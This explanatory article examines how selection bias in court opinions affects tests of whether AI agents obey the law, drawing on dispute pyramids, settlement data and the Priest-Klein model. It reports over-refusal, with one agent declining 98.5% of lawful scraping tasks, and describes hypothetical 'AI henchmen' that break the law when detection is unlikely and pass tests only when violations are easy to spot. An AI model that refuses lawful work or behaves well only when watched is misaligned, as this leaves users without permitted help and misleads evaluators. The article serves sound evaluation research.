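# Selection bias in litigated cases and the legality testing of AI agents

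## What does a legality test for an AI agent measure, and why use court opinions?

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as sending messages, moving money or running code, as well as answering questions. A legality test is a set of prepared situations in which developers or auditors record what an agent does, to find out whether it obeys the law. Court opinions, the written reasons that judges give for their decisions, are an appealing source of these situations because they describe many in which a judge has already ruled on who broke the law. But they are an unusual sample, because people drop or settle many disputes before a judge rules, and lawful conduct that nobody objects to never reaches court. Scholars of litigation, most of them writing about the United States, have argued since at least the 1980s about how the cases that courts decide differ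 from the rest.

### The proposal for law-following AI

Demand for legality tests comes partly from a proposal about how developers should build agents. In *Law-Following AI*, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues (2025) argue that in high-stakes settings, especially government, an agent should refuse to break the law for its principal, the person or organisation whose instructions it carries out. They contrast such agents with "AI henchmen", which are loyal to the principal and ignore the law whenever a violation would help the principal and probably go unpunished.

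Older schemes for automated compliance had programmers translate a few legal rules into code. O'Keefe and colleagues rely instead on language models' ability to read statutes and cases in ordinary prose. They prioritize core criminal, constitutional and tort law over niche regulation, and they would let an agent take some legal risk. The agents they have in mind could do any computer task as well as a human expert. No system could do that when they wrote, but weaker agents can break the law too.

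For some uses, they suggest, the state could require anyone who wants to deploy an agent to demonstrate beforehand that it is law-following. This policy cannot work without some way to determine whether a given agent follows the law well enough. Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) make the same point. More than forty scholars discussed the proposal at the workshop, held in Cambridge in August 2025.

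The henchman makes legality harder to measure. O'Keefe and colleagues compare it to a drug smuggler who keeps to the speed limit because the consequences of a traffic stop would far outweigh the time saved by speeding. Such an agent would pass any test in which lawbreaking was easy to detect and had serious consequences. A tester who records only conduct therefore needs some situations in which breaking the law would be advantageous and unlikely to be noticed.

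### The parts of a legality test

Each test scenario has facts, a task, a range of actions open to the agent, and a label marking which of those actions would be lawful. The tester runs the agent, compares what it did with the label, and adds up the results into a score. In *Copyright-Bench* (Hui, Bloomfield and Kolt, 2026), for example, the agent must pick an image for a use such as a commercial web page. It chooses from a folder containing both public-domain and copyrighted pictures, with a notice in each file's metadata. The score is a violation rate, the share of tasks in which the agent picks at least one restricted image. Every task has a lawful solution, so the agent never has to infringe to complete one.

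An agent that refuses everything would look perfect if judged only by its violation rate. *ScrapeBench* (Imperial, Slate and Kolt, 2026), a study of automated website copying, therefore sorts each run into one of four outcomes. If the site prohibits copying, the agent either violates the prohibition or complies with it. If the site has no such prohibition, the agent either does the permissible thing or commits an over-refusal, which is a refusal to do something lawful. Measuring over-refusal matters in practice. When the user's instruction was to ignore the site's terms, Claude Opus 4.6 held back on 99.7% of the sites that prohibited copying, but also on 98.5% of the sites that did not.

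A language model can respond differently to the same request, so a single run is weak evidence of how it behaves. In *EU-Agent-Bench*, Lichkovski, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) repeated each request ten times and averaged the results.

A legality test measures an agent's behaviour rather than its knowledge of the law. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026), a survey of the young field that studies how to make AI systems operate lawfully, notes that most existing evaluations measure how well a system performs legal tasks, and few measure whether an agent complies with the law while doing something else. An agent can know the rules and still break them. Imperial and colleagues found low compliance even among agents that had looked up a site's terms before copying it.

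### Why test builders turn to opinions

Labeling a scenario as legal or illegal is difficult because somebody has to decide what the law requires on those facts, and competent lawyers sometimes disagree. A court has the authority to settle the matter, and it rules on real events, with incidental details that invented scenarios tend to leave out. Li, Hu and colleagues (2025) explain that their privacy test, *PrivaCI-Bench*, draws partly on court cases because most are "highly contextualized and have clean labels with professional judgments".

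Opinions are also public and plentiful. The Caselaw Access Project at Harvard Law School's library has digitised about 40 million pages of American decisions. *GoldCoin* (Fan, Li et al., 2024) reports that the collection includes all official state and federal case law published in book form up to 2020. There is also a theoretical reason to use opinions. Participants at the Cambridge workshop considered having an agent judge the legality of an action by predicting what a court would do. If legality is defined that way for the agent, past rulings are the natural standard for grading its answers.

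An invented example shows how a ruling becomes a scenario. A US warehouse company dismisses anyone who misses more than six shifts in half a year. A packer misses seven and is dismissed. She had sent her supervisor one text about three of those absences, saying that her mother was back in hospital and that she did not know when she would be in. The Family and Medical Leave Act, a federal statute, lets eligible employees take unpaid leave to care for a seriously ill parent and forbids employers from counting that leave against them. But the employee must tell the employer enough to show that the leave may qualify, and the two sides disagree about whether the text did that. The judge decides that it did and that the dismissal was unlawful.

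The test builder now puts an agent in the company's personnel office on the day before the dismissal:

- **Facts:** the attendance policy, the shift records and the supervisor's messages, all in files that the agent can open.
- **Task:** send termination letters by five o'clock to everyone over the limit.
- **Available actions:** send the packer a letter, leave her off the list, or ask a human manager to look at her file.
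- **Label:** sending the letter is unlawful; the other two actions are lawful.
- **Score:** the share of runs in which the agent does not send it.

The same scenario can also test for over-refusal if the records include a colleague who missed seven shifts without giving any reason. Sending that colleague a letter is lawful, so an agent that sends no letters has failed to do something it could lawfully do.

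Converting an opinion into a test takes care, because a judge writes up the facts after reaching a decision and the account may give the answer away. Fan and colleagues had annotators delete the court's analysis from the background of each case before showing it to a model. Opinions can also be incomplete in ways a reader cannot see. Lawfare reports a warning from the workshop that judges often deliberately leave out parts of the reasoning that led them to a result.

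A test builder who labels each case by which side won will get some labels wrong, because the judge may not have decided whether the conduct was legal. If the judge in the packer's case had only refused to dismiss her suit, the opinion would establish only that she might win. If she had lost because she could not prove that she sent the message, the opinion would not establish that an employer who did receive such a message may fire the sender.

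### From grievance to published opinion

The packer's case passes through several stages before anyone can find it in a database, and it could end at nearly any of them. It starts as a grievance, her belief that the company has wronged her. It becomes a claim when she demands something from the company, such as her job back or her lost wages. Her lawyer then files a complaint with a court, setting out the facts and the law she relies on, and the court opens a docket, the running list of everything filed and decided in the case.

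From then on, either side may make a motion, a request for the judge to rule on something. The company might move to dismiss, arguing that the complaint describes no violation even if everything in it is true. Once the parties have exchanged evidence, either might move for summary judgment, arguing that the undisputed facts leave nothing for a trial to resolve. At any point they can reach a settlement, an agreement to end the dispute, usually for money. If they do not settle and she does not give up, the case ends in a judgment, the court's final decision on her claims, after a motion or a trial. The loser may then appeal, asking a higher court to review the judgment for legal error.

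Litigation does not always produce an opinion, because a judge can grant or deny a motion in a one-line order and a jury ordinarily returns its verdict without reasons. When US federal courts do write opinions, they designate some for the official reporters. According to *Large Legal Fictions* (2024), decisions of the appeals courts appear in the *Federal Reporter* and those of the district courts, where trials take place, in the *Federal Supplement*. Lawyers call the other opinions unpublished, although legal databases carry many of them. For a test builder, a reported opinion is any set of written reasons available in a law report or a database.

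No test builder would have read about the packer's dismissal if she had found another job and let the matter go, if the company had paid her three months' wages a week after she filed, or if a jury had awarded her the same sum without explanation. The dismissal would have been just as unlawful in each case.

### Clear cases, boundary cases and the agent's future work

A test score predicts how an agent will behave only if the scenarios resemble the deployment population, meaning all the situations the agent will meet in the use it is being tested for. Neel Guha, a computer scientist who spoke at the Cambridge workshop, put this first among the things to check about any AI benchmark, ahead of subjective labels, outdated answers, test items that leak into training data, and scores that developers can game. Court opinions also raise the leakage problem, because developers train language models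 on large collections of case law and the ruling may already be in a model's training data.

Reported opinions can differ from the deployment population because of a selection effect, meaning that the process that determines which cases we see makes them unrepresentative of all cases. For a legality test, the most important difference is in how hard the cases are. Every legal rule has a decision standard, the point at which lawful conduct becomes unlawful. In the packer's dispute, that point is the amount of information that counts as enough notice. Her text message is close to it, so hers is a boundary case, one in which informed people could expect either result.

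The case would be clear if its facts were further from the legal standard. If the supervisor had approved the leave in writing and the company counted it anyway, that would be plainly unlawful, and a sensible company lawyer would advise paying. If the packer had instead missed seven shifts for no reason she could name, her own lawyer would probably tell her not to sue. Neither version is likely to produce an opinion, and George Priest and Benjamin Klein built a well-known model of litigation on this intuition in 1984. But a personnel agent may well spend most of its time on clear cases like these.

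### What people have built from case law

As of October 2026, no published test appears to place an AI agent in scenarios taken from court opinions and use the rulings as labels. The agent tests described above take their labels from other sources. *EU-Agent-Bench* applies EU legislation to invented requests, *Copyright-Bench* uses the US Copyright Act, and *ScrapeBench* uses websites' own terms and their instructions to automated visitors. According to Lawfare's account, the workshop's discussion of evaluation did not produce a proposal for a test based on court opinions. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* lists case law as a resource for training agents and writing their specifications, but not for testing them.

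Some legality tests use invented cases that no court heard, although their titles or formats suggest real ones. *AUTOLAW* (2025) has "case law generation" in its subtitle, but its scenarios come from a language model that is given a regulation and a type of misconduct and writes a matching violation. For *Safety Compliance* (2025), the model DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote 1,684 cases under the EU's AI Act and 1,012 under its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), with plaintiffs, defendants and arguments on both sides.

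*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a litigation-based test of agents. The researchers modelled ten business-consulting scenarios on the largest recent enforcement actions of ten US federal agencies; one draws on allegations of discriminatory lending that Countrywide Financial paid to settle. Such actions rest on regulators' allegations and need not end in a ruling. The researchers graded the agents against Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models, so the score does not measure legality. They describe a selection effect, though not by that name, when they concede that enforcement actions are a noisy signal because an agency's jurisdiction, budget and political circumstances affect which cases it brings.

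Some tests that ask a model to judge conduct, rather than to act, use real court cases. Fan and colleagues searched the Caselaw Access Project for the privacy rule under HIPAA, the US health-privacy statute. GPT-4 extracted the facts and the court's conclusion from each opinion, and two people trained in privacy law corrected the results. The resulting 107 cases require a model to say whether the rule permits or forbids a disclosure. Li and colleagues reused that material and added 2,462 European cases under the GDPR, partly from websites that track enforcement.

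The two collections have very different proportions of lawful and unlawful conduct. Li and colleagues count 86 permitted disclosures and 19 prohibited ones among the HIPAA cases. All 2,462 GDPR cases are violations, probably in part because there is no reason for an enforcement tracker to list a company that did nothing wrong, so the researchers had to take lawful GDPR examples from corporate privacy policies and synthetic stories. A model that always answered "prohibited" would score 100% on the GDPR cases and about 18% on those 105 HIPAA cases.

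## Which disputes end without a court's decision?

The European privacy cases that Li and colleagues collected include no lawful conduct. Court records in general also omit most lawful conduct, because people seldom sue over it. They omit many unlawful acts as well, because the victims do not pursue them. Researchers have counted some of these missing acts, mainly in the United States. The largest group is probably the acts that nobody complains about, which are also the hardest to count.

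### Conduct that nobody disputes

Most of what a company's personnel staff do is lawful and gives nobody a reason to object. They approve leave, correct payslips and occasionally dismiss someone who knows the company is within its rights. Nobody counts lawful acts, so their share of all conduct can only be inferred, though it is surely large.

Unlawful acts also go unchallenged when the victims do not realise what has happened. Felstiner, Abel and Sarat's *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (1981) divides the path to a dispute into three steps. In "naming", a person recognises that an experience has injured her. In "blaming", she holds someone else responsible and believes that something could be done about it. In "claiming", she asks the person or organisation she blames for a remedy. The claim becomes a dispute if the other side rejects all or part of it.

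Their example is asbestosis, a lung disease. Shipyard workers who had installed insulation for ten years took it for granted that they would have trouble breathing. Until they saw the trouble as a disease, they had no reason to blame their employer or the insulation's manufacturer, or to make a claim against them. The packer in the warehouse example might also never make a claim. She might not know that the law protects time off to care for a parent, she might blame herself for sending such a vague text, or she might complain to her sister but never to the company.

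Felstiner and colleagues argue that most of the losses occur in these early steps, but they offer a framework and don't count the losses themselves. Counting is difficult because asking workers about their symptoms may prompt them to notice an illness. Researchers can sometimes avoid this problem by using documents. For example, they could identify home buyers with unfair loan terms by reading the loan contracts, whether or not the buyers had ever complained.

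A court can rule only on violations that someone has discovered or at least suspected, so court opinions don't cover the well-hidden violations that an AI henchman would be inclined to commit.

Other people know that someone has wronged them but decide that a remedy is not worth the trouble. Miller and Sarat's *Grievances, Claims, and Disputes* (1981) lists six earlier studies of consumer problems, such as faulty appliances and bad used cars, in which between 33% and 80% of the people with a problem made a claim. In Miller and Sarat's own survey, which left out consumer problems worth less than $1,000 (roughly $4,000 in 2026 prices), 87% did. The difference fits the idea that people let small losses go, but the evidence is indirect, and it is weak because the studies defined a problem in different ways.

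### From grievance to lawsuit

Miller and Sarat's survey remains a standard source on how many grievances reach a court. In January 1980, interviewers telephoned about 1,000 randomly chosen households in each of five US federal court districts. They asked whether any member had experienced any of 33 kinds of problem in the past three years, and what the household had done about it. About 40% of households reported at least one grievance serious enough to count.

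The researchers arranged the answers as a "dispute pyramid", which starts with 1,000 grievances and shows how many reach each later stage. They also drew separate pyramids for three kinds of problem that did not fit the general pattern: torts, which are civil wrongs such as causing a car accident; discrimination in jobs, schooling or housing; and disagreements between former spouses.

| Stage reached | All grievances | Torts | Discrimination | Post-divorce |
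|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grievance | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Claim | 718 | 857 | 294 | 879 |
| Dispute | 449 | 201 | 216 | 765 |
| Lawyer used | 103 | 116 | 29 | 588 |
| Court filing | 50 | 38 | 8 | 451 |

Only one grievance in twenty led to a court filing. Many people succeeded without one, since 68% of those who made a claim obtained at least part of what they asked for.

Torts and discrimination both produce few lawsuits, for nearly opposite reasons. Most people with a tort grievance make a claim, and about three-quarters of those claims lead to an agreement without difficulty. Miller and Sarat attribute this to insurance companies, which routinely pay such claims under well-established rules. This suggests that routine payment keeps many accidents in which the fault was plain out of court, although an insurer may also pay a doubtful claim to save the cost of fighting it.

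Seven in ten people with a discrimination grievance never make a claim, and 58% of those who do get nothing. Miller and Sarat suggest two reasons people don't claim: someone unfairly refused a job or home needs to find another more urgently than she needs compensation, and people who complain risk a reputation as troublemakers. The survey could not measure how strong the grievances were, and Miller and Sarat say they do not know how many a court would have upheld. A test builder therefore cannot assume that the discrimination cases courts never decided were weak, or that they were clear violations.

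Fewer than one in four disputes involved a lawyer, and for discrimination the figure was 13%. The exceptions were post-divorce disputes, at 77%, and torts, at 58%. Miller and Sarat attribute the tort figure to the contingent fee, under which the lawyer takes a share of whatever the client recovers and charges nothing if the client loses. Claimants probably often give up because they cannot afford or find a lawyer, so the disputes that reach court are probably worth more money than those that do not. But the survey shows only who used a lawyer, not why others went without, and some of them may have decided that they did not need one.

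Almost half of grievances after a divorce, by contrast, reach a court, often because only a court can change the arrangements for children or maintenance. Much of the courts' work on these cases is administrative, so a high filing rate does not necessarily mean that judges decide many contested questions of law.

The survey is old and excludes the problems of businesses, which limits its use to someone testing a commercial agent. The five districts were diverse but not a random sample of the country, and one person answered for each household. The questions started from problems that people had recognised, so the pyramid has no layer for injuries that went unnoticed. Researchers have since studied the early stages in many other settings. Hammerslev's *The dynamic and iterative pre-dispute phases* draws on 572 articles that apply or cite the naming, blaming and claiming scheme, and emphasises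 how institutions, politics, culture and law influence which problems become disputes. If that is right, the American proportions of 1980 are a poor guide to other countries or decades.

### Why few trials does not mean that nearly all cases settle

People often say that 95% of US civil lawsuits settle. Alexander, Dahlberg and Tucker (2024), in *Settlement as Construct*, trace the figure to studies that subtracted the number of trials from the number of cases filed and counted the rest as settlements. This overstates settlements because judges end many cases by ruling on a motion, without a trial.

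Assuming that every case without a trial was settled can greatly overstate the settlement rate, as employment discrimination suits show. The legal scholar Theodore Eisenberg reports the outcomes of 1,672 such cases in the federal courts between 1988 and 2003. Courts dismissed 19% of them, and the plaintiffs lost another 18% on summary judgment. The parties settled 50% early on and 8% later. The remaining 6% went to trial, where plaintiffs won about a third. The settlement rate was therefore 58%, while subtracting trials from filings would give 94%.

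Of every 1,000 discrimination grievances in the pyramid, about eight became lawsuits. If those eight had ended in the same proportions as the later federal cases, a court would have ended about three of them with a dismissal, a summary judgment or a trial. This estimate indicates only the order of magnitude, because it combines a household survey with lawsuits from later years, and the survey counted discrimination in housing and schooling as well as at work.

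For federal lawsuits more broadly, Eisenberg and Lanvers (2009), in *What is the Settlement Rate and Why Should We Care?*, examined about 3,300 cases from one district in Pennsylvania and one in Georgia. They point out that the settlement rate depends on the purpose of the count. If a plaintiff abandons her suit and receives nothing, a researcher who treats settlement as a sign of plaintiff success should not count her case as settled, but one who wants to know how many disputes end without a final ruling should include it. Treating settlement as plaintiff success, they estimate that about two-thirds of the cases settled. The estimate does not cover state courts, which handle most American lawsuits.

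Alexander and colleagues studied a much larger set of federal cases, using machine-learning models trained on 11 million docket entries. They found that the parties had resolved at least part of the dispute themselves in about 57% of the cases. The models also identified almost 40,000 such resolutions that were missing from the main official database on federal litigation, which records only one ending for each case. A case counted in the 57% can still produce an opinion, because a plaintiff can settle with one defendant and continue against another, or drop one claim and get a ruling on the rest.

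Settlement rates vary by subject and place, from 20% to 84% in the earlier studies that Alexander and colleagues list. The highest figure matches the one in *Contingent Fee Litigation in New York City*, a draft analysis by Helland, Klerman and colleagues (2017) of contingent-fee cases in New York's state courts from 2004 to 2013. New York requires lawyers to file a statement of the amount paid in each of these cases, so researchers can see settlements that would otherwise be private. Contingent-fee lawyers earn nothing from a lost case, so they have a reason to turn away weak ones, which may be why so many of these cases end in payment.

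None of these rates measures how clear the settled cases were. The belief that settlement mostly removes clear cases, in which both sides can foresee the result, rests on theory and indirect evidence. Klerman and Lee conclude in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty* that research has largely confirmed the more modest claim that the disputes that go to trial are not a random sample of all disputes.

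Settlement is often much rarer outside the United States. *Settlement Around the World* (Chang and Klerman, 2022) compared large economies and found rates that were often 20% or lower. National figures are hard to compare because court systems differ in which cases they count and what they record as a settlement. A country whose courts process many uncontested claims for unpaid bills could show a low rate even if people with real disagreements usually settled.

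A low settlement rate could still affect which cases produce opinions. *Speedy Adjudication in Hard Cases and Low Settlement Rates in Easy Cases*, a comparison of Taiwanese courts with US federal courts, reports that easy cases in Taiwan seldom settle. If judges there decide those cases instead, a collection of Taiwanese judgments may contain more easy cases than an American one. A test builder who corrected both collections for selection bias in the same way could make the Taiwanese one worse.

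### Defaults, arbitration, secrecy and guilty pleas

Some lawsuits end in a judgment without anyone arguing about the law. When a defendant does not respond to a suit, the court can enter a default judgment for the plaintiff. US debt-collection cases usually end this way. The Pew Charitable Trusts reported in 2020 that more than 70% did in the places that had data. Debt-collection cases tend to involve modest sums and defendants without lawyers.

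A default judgment is a poor basis for labelling the defendant's conduct unlawful. Some defendants who default do owe the money, but others may never have received the papers, or may have had a good defence and no idea how to raise it. The default rate measures how often defendants fail to respond, and it is a guess to infer from it that their arguments would have been weak.

In arbitration, the parties agree to have a private decision-maker, called an arbitrator, resolve their dispute in place of a judge. Many US employers and consumer businesses put that agreement in their standard contracts. If the packer had signed such a contract on her first day, a judge would probably never have considered her text message. An arbitrator might not have ruled on it either, because arbitration cases can also settle. Alexander and colleagues cite a study of employment arbitration in which 59.1% of the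 cases did.

A contract's arbitration clause sends disputes to an arbitrator instead of a court, whether the violation was obvious or debatable. Such clauses probably reduce the number of court cases involving large companies that use standard terms, and these companies are also likely customers for AI agents. Arbitrators' decisions are usually private, so outsiders can't easily check whether the disputes sent to arbitration were mostly clear or mostly close.

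The parties to a settlement also often promise not to reveal its terms, and the docket may then show only that the plaintiff withdrew the suit. A company has a strong reason to buy silence when the evidence against it is damning, which suggests that confidential settlements hide some clear violations. But a company might also pay to suppress a doubtful accusation that would embarrass it. Even New York's payment records do not show which defendants broke the law, because a large payment does not prove a violation.

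The nearest equivalent to settlement in criminal cases is the guilty plea. The defendant admits an offence, usually in the hope of a lighter charge or sentence, and there is no trial. According to the Pew Research Center's analysis of official court figures, about 90% of federal criminal defendants in the 2022 fiscal year pleaded guilty. Courts or prosecutors dropped the charges against 8%, and only 2% went to trial. These figures do not cover state courts, which handle most American prosecutions.

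Guilty pleas probably remove many clear crimes from the cases that courts decide, since a defendant who faces overwhelming evidence has little to gain from a trial. A bookkeeper who transfers her employer's money to her own account and leaves a full record of it will usually be convicted without a judge having to explain why that was theft. But a defendant whose conduct was arguably lawful may also plead guilty if the sentence after a trial could be many years longer than the one on offer, so the plea rate does not measure clear guilt.

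## Why might the cases that courts decide lie near the legal boundary?

Priest and Klein's *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (1984) gives the main theoretical reason to expect settlement to remove clear cases. Two parties who agree on how a trial would end have little reason to pay for one, and they are more likely to agree when the case is clear. The paper's mathematical model of this idea is best known for predicting that plaintiffs win about half of all trials. People often confuse that prediction with the claim that the cases at trial are close, which is the claim a test builder mainly needs.

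### Disputes as points on a line

In the Priest-Klein model, every dispute is a point on a line. Its position, y, measures how far the defendant's conduct went in the unlawful direction. The decision standard, y*, is another point on the same line. The plaintiff wins if y is at or above y*.

Klerman, Lee and Liu (2018), in *Litigation and Selection with Correlated Two-Sided Incomplete Information*, illustrate this with a traffic accident in which y is the speed of the defendant's car and y* is a speed limit of 30 miles per hour. Priest and Klein assume that the court will measure y correctly, so the plaintiff's true chance of winning is either 0% or 100%.

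Before the trial, neither side knows y exactly, but each can estimate it. The driver remembers glancing at the speedometer, the injured person saw the car coming, and both have talked to witnesses. The plaintiff's estimate is yp = y + εp and the defendant's is yd = y + εd, where the errors εp and εd are independent and normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ. About two-thirds of estimates fall within one σ of y, so a larger σ means the parties are more uncertain.

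Each side knows that its estimate could be wrong and turns it into a probability. Pp is the plaintiff's estimate of the chance that the plaintiff will win. Pd is the defendant's estimate of the same chance, so an optimistic defendant has a low Pd. The formulas are:

Pp = Φ((yp − y*)/σ)

Pd = Φ((yd − y*)/σ)

Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below a point x standard deviations above the mean. It equals 50% when x is 0, about 84% when x is 1, and about 16% when x is −1. If σ is 5 miles per hour, a plaintiff who estimates the car's speed at 30 puts her chance of winning at 50%. If she estimates it at 35, she puts her chance at 84%.

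### When the parties go to trial

Whether the parties settle depends on what each expects to gain or lose at trial. If the plaintiff wins, the defendant pays damages of J. A trial would cost the plaintiff Cp and the defendant Cd, and negotiating a settlement would cost them Sp and Sd.

The plaintiff will not accept less than PpJ − Cp + Sp, which is the damages she expects on average, minus the cost of a trial, plus the cost of settling. The defendant will not pay more than PdJ + Cd − Sd. They go to trial if her minimum is higher than his maximum:

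PpJ − Cp + Sp > PdJ + Cd − Sd

If C is the two sides' combined cost of a trial and S is their combined cost of settling, this simplifies to:

Pp − Pd > (C − S)/J

The left side is how much higher the plaintiff rates her chance of winning than the defendant does. The right side is the extra cost of a trial as a share of the damages. Economists call this rule the Landes-Posner-Gould condition.

Suppose the damages are $100,000, and each side would spend $15,000 on a trial or $5,000 on a settlement. C is then $30,000, S is $10,000, and the threshold is 20 percentage points. If the plaintiff thinks she has a 60% chance of winning and the defendant thinks she has a 30% chance, she wants at least $50,000 and he will pay at most $40,000, so they go to trial. If he instead thinks her chance is 45%, he will pay up to $55,000, and they can settle for any sum between $50,000 and $55,000.

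A disagreement about the facts matters most when the facts are near the standard. In the table below, the defendant's estimate is always one σ lower than the plaintiff's, and the threshold is 20 points.

| Plaintiff's estimate | Defendant's estimate | Pp | Pd | Gap in points | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3σ above y* | 2σ above y* | 99.9% | 97.7% | 2 | Settlement |
| 2σ above y* | 1σ above y* | 97.7% | 84.1% | 14 | Settlement |
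| 1σ above y* | at y* | 84.1% | 50.0% | 34 | Trial |
| at y* | 1σ below y* | 50.0% | 15.9% | 34 | Trial |
| 1σ below y* | 2σ below y* | 15.9% | 2.3% | 14 | Settlement |
| 2σ below y* | 3σ below y* | 2.3% | 0.1% | 2 | Settlement |

If σ is 5 miles per hour, the plaintiff in the top row believes that the car was travelling at 45 and the defendant believes 40, so both are nearly certain that it broke the limit. In the fourth row, they believe that it was travelling at 30 and 25. They still disagree by 5 miles per hour, but the plaintiff thinks she has an even chance of winning and the defendant thinks the plaintiff will probably lose.

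### How strongly trials cluster near the standard

The table holds the parties' disagreement fixed, but in the model it varies from case to case. When the defendant is the more pessimistic side, the parties settle even if the facts are exactly at the standard. If we average over all possible errors and keep the threshold at 20 points, about 32% of disputes exactly at the standard go to trial, compared with about 24% of those one σ away, 9% at two σ and 1% at three.

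The phrase "courts decide the close cases" overstates this pattern. Suppose that 100 disputes lie exactly at the standard and 900 lie two σ away from it. Under the model, about 32 of the 100 and 80 of the 900 will go to trial. Disputes at the standard therefore make up 10% of all disputes but a little over a quarter of trials. A test builder who accepts the model should expect boundary cases to be more common among trials than among disputes, without assuming that they are the majority.

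*The Priest-Klein hypotheses* (Lee and Klerman, 2016) shows that the chance of a trial depends on a dispute's distance from the legal standard, measured in σ, the standard deviation of the errors in the parties' estimates. If those estimates become ten times as accurate, the range of disputes likely to reach trial narrows to a tenth of its width. For example, if σ is 5 miles per hour, a driver who was doing 35 in a 30 zone is one σ over the limit. A recording that reduced σ to half a mile per hour would put the same driver ten σ over, and the parties would almost certainly settle.

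The clustering also depends on how much more a trial costs than a settlement. If cheaper trials lowered the threshold in the table to 10 points, the two disputes with a 14-point gap would also go to trial. If a trial cost no more than a settlement, the threshold would be zero, all six disputes would go to trial, and the clustering would disappear. So the model gives less reason to expect close cases in suits where the damages are very large compared with the legal costs.

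Some of the model's other assumptions probably lead it to overstate how tightly cases cluster near the legal boundary. Priest and Klein assume that the parties settle whenever some amount would suit them both. Klerman and Lee call this assumption much less obvious than its converse, that the parties go to trial when no such amount exists. A plaintiff who holds out for too much may end up in a trial that both sides wanted to avoid, even in a clear case. The model also leaves out what the parties might learn from each other's offers.

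Priest and Klein also assume that every plaintiff can credibly threaten a trial, however weak her case. A driver who was plainly under the limit would therefore pay a small sum to end the suit. In practice the injured person might give up instead, but neither outcome produces a ruling. Their model treats every unsettled case as a trial, although judges end many lawsuits on motions.

### Five claims and their proofs

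Priest and Klein supported their conclusions with graphs and simulations. Waldfogel (1995), in *The Selection Hypothesis and the Relationship between Trial and Plaintiff Victory*, wrote the model out formally, and Lee and Klerman supplied the missing proofs in 2016. Much of the difficulty had been working out what Priest and Klein were claiming. Klerman and Lee's later essay on the model separates five claims:

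| Claim | What it means | Status in the Priest-Klein model |
|---|---|---|
| Trial selection | Disputes that go to trial are not a random sample of all disputes. | Proved |
| Fifty-percent limit | As the parties' estimates become more accurate, the share of trials that plaintiffs win approaches 50%. | Proved for equal stakes |
| Fifty-percent bias | Plaintiffs' share of trial wins is closer to 50% than it would be if every dispute went to trial. | True for equal stakes and very accurate parties; otherwise only sometimes true |
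| Asymmetric stakes | The side with more at stake wins more than half of trials. | Proved as the parties become very accurate |
| No inferences | Plaintiffs' share of trial wins reveals nothing about the legal standard. | Generally false |

In this model, the trial selection and fifty-percent claims both follow from the tendency of close cases to go to trial.

**The fifty-percent limit.** Lee and Klerman's proof starts by measuring each dispute's distance from the standard in units of σ, so that z = (y − y*)/σ. Let Π(z) be the chance that a dispute at distance z goes to trial, and let g(y) describe how common disputes are at each point on the line. The share of trials that plaintiffs win is:

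W = [∫ from 0 to ∞ of Π(z) g(σz + y*) dz] ÷ [∫ from −∞ to ∞ of Π(z) g(σz + y*) dz]

The top of the fraction covers the trials that plaintiffs win, and the bottom covers all trials. As σ shrinks towards zero, g(σz + y*) approaches g(y*), because any continuous curve is nearly flat over a short enough stretch. This limit is the same for every z, so it cancels out. That leaves Π(z), which is symmetric when the stakes are equal, so a dispute one σ above the standard is as likely to go to trial as one σ below it. Plaintiffs therefore win half of the trials. To complete the proof, Lee and Klerman had to show that Π(z) falls quickly enough for both integrals to be finite.

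The result describes a limit that real litigation cannot reach, because parties with perfect estimates would never go to trial. Siegelman and Waldfogel (1999), in *Toward a taxonomy of disputes*, criticise earlier researchers for concentrating on the 50% prediction, which holds only in this limit. Priest and Klein believed that American courts were close to the limit because they took a trial rate of about 1% to mean that 99% of cases settled. The true settlement rate is much lower, so Klerman and Lee think real litigation is far from the limit.

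Gelbach (2016), in *The Reduced Form of Litigation Models and the Plaintiff's Win Rate*, also finds that Priest and Klein miscalculate the parties' beliefs, because their formulas ignore what the parties might know about disputes in general. If nearly everyone on a road drives at 25, a plaintiff who estimates 32 should suspect that her estimate is too high. Lee and Klerman treat the formulas as describing parties who do not know how disputes are spread along the line. They show that the limit is still 50% if the parties know this and account for it.

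Even when the parties are accurate and have equal stakes, a model with the same trial condition need not produce a 50% win rate. Gelbach constructs an example in which plaintiffs can win any share of trials, depending on whose beliefs better predict the result when the parties disagree. In the Priest-Klein model, the two sides' estimates are equally reliable.

The **fifty-percent bias** claim covers the ordinary situation in which the parties make sizeable errors, so it would be more useful than the limit if it always held. Lee and Klerman prove it for any level of accuracy if the stakes are equal, the parties do not know how disputes are distributed, and that distribution is symmetric and log-concave (a condition that the bell curve meets). They also show that neither symmetry nor log-concavity is enough on its own.

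**Asymmetric stakes.** A manufacturer sued over a faulty product may have more at stake than the plaintiff, because losing would damage its reputation and help other people to sue. Lee and Klerman represent this by letting the plaintiff gain αJ from a victory that costs the defendant J. The trial condition becomes:

αPp − Pd > (C − S)/J

When α is less than 1, the defendant has more to lose than the plaintiff and will pay extra to settle cases he expects to lose. The cases most likely to reach trial therefore lie on the lawful side of the standard. The packer's employer could be in this position if a ruling for her would encourage hundreds of other workers to sue. Reported rulings about such companies could then make employers' conduct in leave disputes look more lawful than it usually is.

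Clear cases can go to trial when the plaintiff stands to gain sufficiently more than the defendant stands to lose. If the threshold is 20 points and the plaintiff's gain is more than 1.2 times the defendant's loss, the defendant will not offer enough to satisfy her even if both sides are certain that she will win. This might happen when a plaintiff cares more about a public judgment than about the money. Court opinions can therefore include plain violations without contradicting the model.

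Priest and Klein thought that selection would prevent people from inferring changes in the law from how often plaintiffs win at trial. If the speed limit rose from 30 to 40, driving at 31 would become clearly lawful, and disputes about it would settle. The new trials would be about speeds near 40, and plaintiffs would still win roughly half of them.

Klerman and Lee (2014), in *Inferences from Litigated Cases*, reply that selection is only partial, so a change in the law can still show up in the win rate. Gelbach thinks they are too optimistic because their conditions are hard to check. Either way, the results of decided cases do not directly measure how often the law is broken. For example, the share of prohibited disclosures in the HIPAA collection is not an estimate of how often hospitals and insurers break the privacy rule.

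### Why an even split of wins does not mean close cases

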